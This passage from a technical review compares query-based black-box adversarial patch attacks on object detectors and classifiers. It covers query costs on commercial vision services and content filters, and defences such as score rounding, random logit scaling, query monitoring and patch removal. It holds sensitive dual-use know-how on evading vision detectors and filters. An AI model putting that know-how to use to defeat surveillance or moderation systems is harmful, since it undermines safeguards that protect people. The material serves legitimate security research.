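Such an average also understates how many queries per image the attack would need to succeed on every image. Suppose 22% of the attacks succeeded after 1,000 queries and the others would each have needed 20,000. The true average would be nearly 16,000, but the query limit lowers the reported average to about 3,330. If the attack would fail on some images however long it ran, no number of queries would be enough for full success.

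The limit also makes attacks look more similar than they are. On Faster R-CNN, PRFA's average query count is only 12% lower than Square Attack's 3,786. But if successful attacks took 1,000 queries with both methods, these averages would imply that PRFA succeeded on 22% of the images and Square Attack on 7%. A graph of the share of images attacked successfully within 100, 1,000 and 4,000 queries would show the difference directly.

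### Which costs come from detection itself

Some of the likely reasons for the gap apply to classifiers too:

| Reason for extra queries | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | The attacker may have to defeat all of them | One label per image is the usual target |
| Replacement boxes | A hidden box can take the place of the removed one | No equivalent |
| Lost signal | Scores vanish below the reporting threshold | Only if the model withholds some scores |
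| One pattern for many images | Each variation may need many images | The same |
| Changes of angle, scale or light | Each image may need several views | The same |

Hiding every object in a photograph is much harder than hiding one. If a search can hide any single object within its query budget 90% of the time, and success on each object is independent, it hides all seven objects in a typical COCO photograph only 48% of the time. To hide all seven in 90% of such photographs, it would need a success rate of 98.5% per object. An attacker who wants to hide only one person doesn't need this higher rate.

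Replacement boxes give the detector a second way to find the same object. A classifier's probabilities sum to one, so lowering the correct class's probability raises the others, and the attack succeeds once another class has the highest probability. A drop from 0.92 to 0.45 is enough if another class reaches 0.46. On a detector, the same drop leaves the person in the list of detections, and under PatchBandit's rule the score would still have to fall to 0.10.

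How much signal an attacker loses depends on what the model returns. A classifier that returns every score has no reporting threshold to hide the low ones, but a classifier that returns only its top label, as in DevoPatch's setting, gives the attacker much less guidance than a detector's scores do.

The last two reasons have little to do with detection. *You Only Query Once* had to find one perturbation for many images on classifiers, and according to an overview by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, Google's toaster patch attack averaged over changes of view against two classifiers. A difference in query counts between BBNP's universal patch and Square Attack's single-image perturbations is therefore due more to universality than to the detector.

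### The number of possible boxes

Liang and colleagues give another reason. Two corners define a box, so the number of possible boxes in an image with d pixels grows with d². They give the complexity of classification as d and conclude that attacking a detector takes far more queries than attacking a classifier.

No detector considers every possible rectangle in an image. A 640 × 480 image contains about 24 billion, but even Faster R-CNN starts from only about 20,000 reference boxes for a 1000 × 600 image. If the image's width and height double, the number of pixels grows 4-fold and the number of possible rectangles about 16-fold. Faster R-CNN's reference boxes grow only 4-fold, and DETR still predicts 100 boxes.

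The comparison with classification is also uneven, because it seems to set a detector's possible outputs against a classifier's inputs. A classifier's number of labels doesn't depend on the image size, so the linear figure probably refers to the pixels an attacker can change. But an attacker changes the same pixels when the target is a detector.

A single query returns all the final boxes, whether the detector considered 100 boxes or 20,000. The measured query counts also don't suggest that attacking a detector takes d times as many queries as attacking a classifier, where d is the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so multiplying the ResNet-50 classifier's 73 queries by d would give 3.7 million. Square Attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by almost half within 4,000 queries.

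The number of boxes affects how many replacements are available. Faster R-CNN has roughly one reference box for every 30 pixels, so a person whose box covers 100 × 300 pixels has about 1,000 reference boxes centred on them. Most are the wrong size or shape. Those that fit well cover nearly the same pixels, so a patch that weakens one will often weaken its neighbours too. Replacements probably make the search longer, but by far less than a factor of 1,000.

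More boxes also mean more matching for an objective like PRFA's. With 100 boxes and seven objects, all of one class, each query requires 700 overlap calculations, but no extra detector calls.

### When the detector is the cheaper target

PatchBandit used a median of 177 queries on Faster R-CNN, far fewer than the averages of more than 3,000 in PRFA's tests. PatchBandit's task is easier because the attacker has to suppress only one class and can give the patch's pixels any value, though the median patch covered only 0.92% of the image.

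Patches of a similar size can take more queries to find on a classifier. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks a ResNet-50 classifier with sparse occlusions, compares its method with earlier patch attacks at about 1% and 2% of the image area and reports high success rates "within a few thousand queries". This is not evidence that Faster R-CNN is easier to attack than ResNet-50, because a median is the point by which half the attacks had finished, while a high success rate also includes slower ones. Some of PatchBandit's successes may also come from covering the object.

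The number of queries needed also varies widely between detectors. PatchBandit probably needed about 6,400 calls on YOLOS, 36 times as many as on Faster R-CNN. The order of detectors can reverse with a different attack. PatchBandit needed fewer calls on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv5, but in Liang and colleagues' test, Square Attack used more queries on Faster R-CNN than on any other detector, including YOLOv3, although the models and tasks differed between the two studies.

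Work done before the first query can matter even more. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a targeted success rate above 90% on classifiers with fewer than three queries on average. Its attack, BASES, prepares the perturbation on a group of local models and queries the target only to adjust how much weight each local model gets. The paper also reports that BASES fooled detectors significantly more often than transfer alone did. BASES doesn't make patches, and those results don't isolate how many extra queries detectors require, but its low query count shows that an attacker can do much of the search on local models.

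### A fair test

Detectors may generally take more queries to attack than classifiers, because replacement boxes and multiple objects give the attacker more to defeat. As of October 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have measured the difference using the same images, patch area and search method for both.

A fair test could compare a ResNet-50 classifier with a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-50. Each photograph would contain one object that both models recognise, with a 40 × 40 patch area in the same place for both. Square Attack would repaint blocks inside that area, using the same random starting patterns and query limit for each model. Placing a plain grey square there instead would show how often covering the area is enough to fool each model.

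The researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal success, because hiding an object has no exact equivalent in classification. They could report the share of attacks that had succeeded after each number of queries for several detector thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.10. *STROKE* already separates results taken from other papers, which it says are "not fully matched reruns", from comparisons that use the same images, hardware and query-counting method. A second round could add one complication at a time, first another object in the photograph and then a higher reporting threshold during the search, to measure how many queries each one adds.

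## Commercial services and defences against query-based search

In most of the experiments so far, the detector ran on the researchers' own computers, where calls were almost free and unlimited. A company that sells image analysis over the internet can charge for each call, delay its responses and choose which scores to return.

### What the services return

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, recorded the outputs and prices of five large providers. The paper calls the services detectors, but they are content filters that label a whole image as, for example, violent or pornographic. For pornography, they returned:

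| Provider | Output | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | One of three labels and a probability | $0.17 |
| Alibaba | One of three labels and a score from 0 to 100 | $0.27 |
| AWS | Categories such as "suggestive" and a score | $1.00 |
| Azure | True or false and a probability | $1.00 |
| Google | A phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or "unknown" | $1.50 |

These outputs and prices date from 2019, and the providers may have changed them since.

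In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked Google and Azure services that find individual objects. Google still charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests. Azure left out every object smaller than 5% of the image. If the 5% refers to area, Azure would report both people in the street photograph, whose boxes cover about 10% and 6% of the image, but not the mannequin, whose box covers 2%. It would also leave out a false object the size of a 40 × 40 patch, which covers 0.5%.

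### The price of thousands of calls

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, give 0.5 to 2 seconds as the typical time for one answer from a cloud service. At that speed and Google's price, the earlier attacks would cost:

| Attack | Calls | Price | Time, one call after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBandit on YOLOv5, median | 1,079 | $1.62 | 9 to 36 minutes |
| PRFA at its limit | 4,000 | $6 | 33 minutes to 2.2 hours |
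| BBNP, 1 photograph per variation | 110,000 | $165 | 15 to 61 hours |
| UPPA, 150 people and 10 transformations | 825,000 | $1,238 | 5 to 19 days |
| BBNP, 100 photographs per variation | 11 million | $16,500 | 64 to 255 days |

Price is therefore not a serious obstacle to attacking one image. It matters more for a universal patch, although waiting time may be a bigger problem.

Some services handle several requests at once. Wu and colleagues received one answer from Google in 0.45 seconds and twenty in 1.1 seconds. On Imagga, another commercial service, one answer took 1.7 seconds and twenty took 22 seconds. Chen and colleagues found that frequent requests to Google could slow data transfer, and that Google rejected some images that were within its size limits.

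### Five content filters

Li and colleagues used two attacks that rely on the services' outputs but use no patch. One changes the pixels showing the person a few at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score most. The other starts with the person painted over and restores as many original pixels as it can without the filter flagging the image.

The median number of queries for a successful attack ranged from 50 to 1,710, depending on the filter and the attack. The longest took 2,820 queries to Baidu, which would have cost 48 cents, but the researchers stayed within the providers' free allowances. AWS allowed only 5,000 free queries a month, too few to run these two attacks there.

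Success rates for the two attacks ranged from 19% to 100%. According to the abstract, attacks that concentrate on the subject of the image succeed more than 90% of the time, but even the best of these exceeded 90% on only three of the eleven filters. Simple changes that require no search, such as added noise or extra brightness, got past every filter if they were strong enough. The filters also missed many unaltered images. Google's flagged only 30 of 100 violent images, and Azure's flagged 54 of 100 pornographic ones. The study shows that attackers could query commercial services cheaply in 2019, but not how well a patch would work against a detector that returns bounding boxes.

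### Why attacks may be weaker online

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers overestimate black-box attacks because they usually test them on local models. To check this, they put three image classifiers behind their own cloud service. They measured the response times of Google's and Imagga's services but didn't attack them.

With 1,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded less often through the cloud service than on local copies of the same classifiers. So did Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients and reuses its earlier estimates. A third attack, SimBA, succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings.

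Cloud services differ from local tests mainly in how they prepare the image. In many local tests, the attacker changes the image after it has been shrunk to the size the model expects. A cloud service receives the full-size image and then shrinks it, so the attacker has to search more pixels, many of which have no effect on the result. Services also often accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression can erase faint changes.

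A visible patch should survive compression better than faint changes, but shrinking the image affects it too. If a service reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 640, a 40-pixel patch ends up about 6 pixels wide.

Testing three attacks on three classifiers with 100 images took 120 hours, or about eight minutes per image for each pair of attack and classifier. Sending queries for several images at once made the attacks about five times faster.

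### Ghost objects on Google and Azure

Chen and colleagues tested real object detectors, but their goal was to slow the detector down by making it report a large number of ghost objects. Their attack copies pieces of other photographs into the image and then reduces the changes until each pixel's change is within a set limit, which leaves a faint change across the image rather than a patch.

An attack succeeded if it added more than 20 objects within 4,000 queries. At the loosest limit, the success rate was 81–83% on YOLOv8, 15–18% on Google and 0% on Azure. Halving the limit reduced Google's rate to 0% as well.

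Azure's result is weak evidence of how robust its detector is, because Azure's size rule alone makes a successful attack nearly impossible. More than 20 objects that each cover at least 5% of the image can't fit without overlapping.

The abstract gives the average cost of an attack as less than $1, which is hard to reconcile with Google's price. If the 82 failed attacks out of 100 each used all 4,000 queries, the failures alone cost $492, or about $27 for each of the 18 successes. The abstract's figure may leave out the queries to Google.

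The low success rate on Google suggests that commercial detectors can be harder to attack than open models, at least when the attacker wants to add many objects. Hiding one person with a patch may be easier, but none of the three studies tested that.

### Querying or transferring

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (August 2025) argues for transferring patches from a local detector, or surrogate, instead of querying the target. It says that query attacks usually have high costs and easily raise alarms, but gives no figures alongside either claim. The cost claim is plausible for universal patches but not for PatchBandit, which cost $1.62.

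There is little evidence on whether these attacks trigger alarms in commercial services. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower transfers and rejected images to Google's management of requests and computing resources, not to Google recognising an attack. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary websites also send many images in a short time, so a strict limit on queries would affect paying customers. A limit loose enough for those customers would not have stopped Li and colleagues' attacks, which needed fewer than 3,000 queries.

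Li and colleagues also object to surrogate models. They argue that an earlier surrogate-based attack relied on knowledge of the target's training data, and that attacks transfer poorly to complicated detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* partly supports them. Its patches succeeded on at most 52% of images when tested on detectors not used in training. The paper's measure of success is strict because no returned box may touch the hidden person, but lenient because hiding one person per image is enough.

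The lack of data may be a smaller problem than it seems. Chen and colleagues used a local model to collect their image pieces from public datasets for less than $3. Changing the dataset or the model that selected the pieces made little difference to the success rate. They still needed queries to turn the pieces into an attack, so their results don't show that transfer alone would have worked.

Whether transfer or querying is the better method depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker targeting a closed surveillance system may never see its output, in which case transfer is the only option. If the same detector is sold as a product, the attacker can query a private copy without a provider limiting queries or watching for attacks. An attacker can also combine the two methods, as GARSDC does.

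### Withholding or rounding scores

A service can make a search harder by returning less precise scores. In the two-pixel example of NES, the detector's scores for the person were 0.77, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.85 across the four variations. If the service rounded scores to the nearest 0.25, all four would become 0.75, and the estimated gradient would be zero.

A search that makes larger changes can still move the output from one rounded value to the next. Google's filter returned only a phrase, so Li and colleagues could not run their pixel-by-pixel attack, which needs a number. The attack that restores a painted-over person still succeeded on 78% of pornographic images and 75% of violent images.

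Withholding all scores makes a search much slower, as Ilyas and colleagues found on a classifier, but the Evaporate Attack worked on detectors without using scores.

Withholding confidence scores leaves the detections unchanged but makes them less useful. A shop that wants an alarm only for people detected with a score above 0.8 can't set that threshold if the service returns "person" without a score.

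### Randomising scores

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, keep the scores but make them unreliable. Logits are the raw numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities. The defence multiplies all the logits by a new random number, m, for every query:

new logits = m × logits, with m drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 10

Multiplying the logits by a positive number m keeps the classes in the same order, so the top label doesn't change. Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits of 2 and 1, which gives the first class a probability of 0.73. An attacker's change narrows the gap from 1 to 0.8, which should lower the probability to 0.69. If m was 1 for the first query and is 3 for the second, the service returns 0.92 instead. The attacker sees the probability rise and discards the change, even though it was useful.

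On a ResNet-50 classifier with a limit of 10,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 60% with a range of 0.5 to 10, and to 49% with a range of 0.5 to 1,000. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same, but its probabilities became less reliable. On a smaller classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points with the narrower range.

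An attacker can reduce the randomness by submitting each image several times and averaging the scores. In a test with the narrower range, ten submissions per image raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, but the successful attacks took an average of 5,164 queries instead of 47. The defence does little against attacks that use only labels.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested only classifiers and used no patches. Their finding of no lost accuracy may not hold for detectors, because users compare a detector's scores with a threshold. For example, if a detector converts one logit per box into a score, a person scored at 0.45 would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.4. With m = 3, the score would fall to 0.35 and the alarm would not go off, even without an attack.

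### Scores that point the wrong way

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that uses the classifier's own gradients to work out, for each image, which direction would help an attacker. It then returns slightly false probabilities that suggest a different direction, while leaving the top label unchanged. The defence uses no randomness, so submitting the same image again doesn't help the attacker.

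With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a small classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%. Random Logit Scaling cut it to 47.3% in the same test. On a transformer classifier, gradient confusion cut the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence called AAA cut it further, to 26.7%.

The paper's theory links the defence's effect to the angle between the true direction and the false one. For very small random steps, the chance that an attacker wrongly keeps or rejects a change is at least this angle divided by 180°. The angle averaged about 25° to 28° in a test with ten images, which gives an error rate of only 14–16%. That seems too low to explain the whole fall in attack success, so the defence may also work in ways this calculation leaves out.

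Two versions of Square Attack that the researchers had adapted to get around such defences succeeded 24% and 30% of the time on the transformer, less often than the ordinary version. They were evidently poorly adapted to this defence, and a better adaptation might succeed more often.

This defence also distorts the scores. Added up over all classes, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. Since every loss for one class is a gain for another, the defence moved about 0.29 of the probability between classes, which could turn a score of 0.75 into 0.46. The average difference of 0.58 also exceeds the researchers' limit of 0.5, perhaps because the program adjusts the probabilities again after applying the limit.

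This defence, too, has been tested only on classifiers and without patches. On a detector, it would have to calculate false scores for every returned box and keep them usable with a customer's threshold.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

A provider can also keep a history of each user's queries and look for sequences that suggest the user is building an attack, instead of checking each image separately. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this for image classifiers in 2019.

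Patch searches should produce a clear pattern in the queries. If the attacker changes only a 40 × 40 patch in the street photograph, 99.5% of the pixels stay the same from one query to the next. An attacker searching for a universal patch repeatedly submits the same set of photographs with different patches.

Monitoring could cause false alarms, however. A fixed camera above an empty car park also sends thousands of nearly identical images, as does a customer who checks every frame of a video. To tell these users from attackers, the provider would have to store some record of their images. Attackers can also adapt to monitoring, so a test with attacks that don't adapt may overstate how many a provider would catch.

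### Finding and removing the patch

The defences above interfere with the search. Others try to make the finished patch harmless before the detector sees it.

The simplest defence is a noise filter. Li and colleagues applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to images before sending them to the commercial services. It stopped their pixel-by-pixel attack completely, but lowered the success rate of the attack that restores a painted-over person by only about 10%. The filter removes isolated pixels but leaves large blocks mostly intact, so it would probably do little against a patch. It also made the services somewhat less accurate on normal images.

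Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared defences made for patches. They used 94 patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors, with 94,000 images in all. Without a defence, the patches left an average AP for people of 30.7. The three best defences gave these results:

| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP for any detector and attack |
|---|---|---|
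| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |

NutNet looks for blocks of the image that differ from normal photographs, while PAD and NAPGuard use separate models to locate the patch. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, too long for live video. NutNet is among the fastest defences tested.

NAPGuard located patches more precisely than any other defence, but NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks. Natural-looking patches were harder to defend against, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to how closely they resemble ordinary image content. Training existing defences on the new collection of patches raised AP by an average of 15 points. Attacks designed against a particular defence still got past many of the defences.

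*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) replaces suspicious areas of an image instead of deleting them. It lays a checkerboard over the image and uses a diffusion model to redraw first the black squares and then the white ones, each time from the surrounding content. It then sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, keeping the original pixels where the change was small and using the redrawn ones where it was large.

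The method reached an mAP of 89.3% against patches that hide objects and cut the success rate of patches that create false objects to 24.8%. Older defences can make detection worse by deleting harmless parts of an image, and Ma and colleagues designed the method to avoid this risk. But sorting into two groups nearly always produces a second group, even if the image contains no patch. The defence therefore redraws parts of clean images too, which might alter how a small or distant person appears.

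Both studies test real object detectors, but with attackers who know the detector's internals. Zheng and colleagues make all their patches with gradients, and Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who has the detector's weights. Patches made by queries could be easier for defences to find. PatchBandit's, for example, start as random colours and may keep much of that noise, which differs sharply from a normal photograph. BBNP's patches look more natural and could be harder to find, as AdvLogo's patches were for Segment and Complete.

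If a service removes patches before running its detector, the scores it returns already include the effect of the defence. The search then favours patches that survive removal, even if the attacker doesn't know that the service has a defence. Testing a defence only on finished patches misses this effect, so researchers would have to run the whole search against the defended detector and count how many more queries the search needs.
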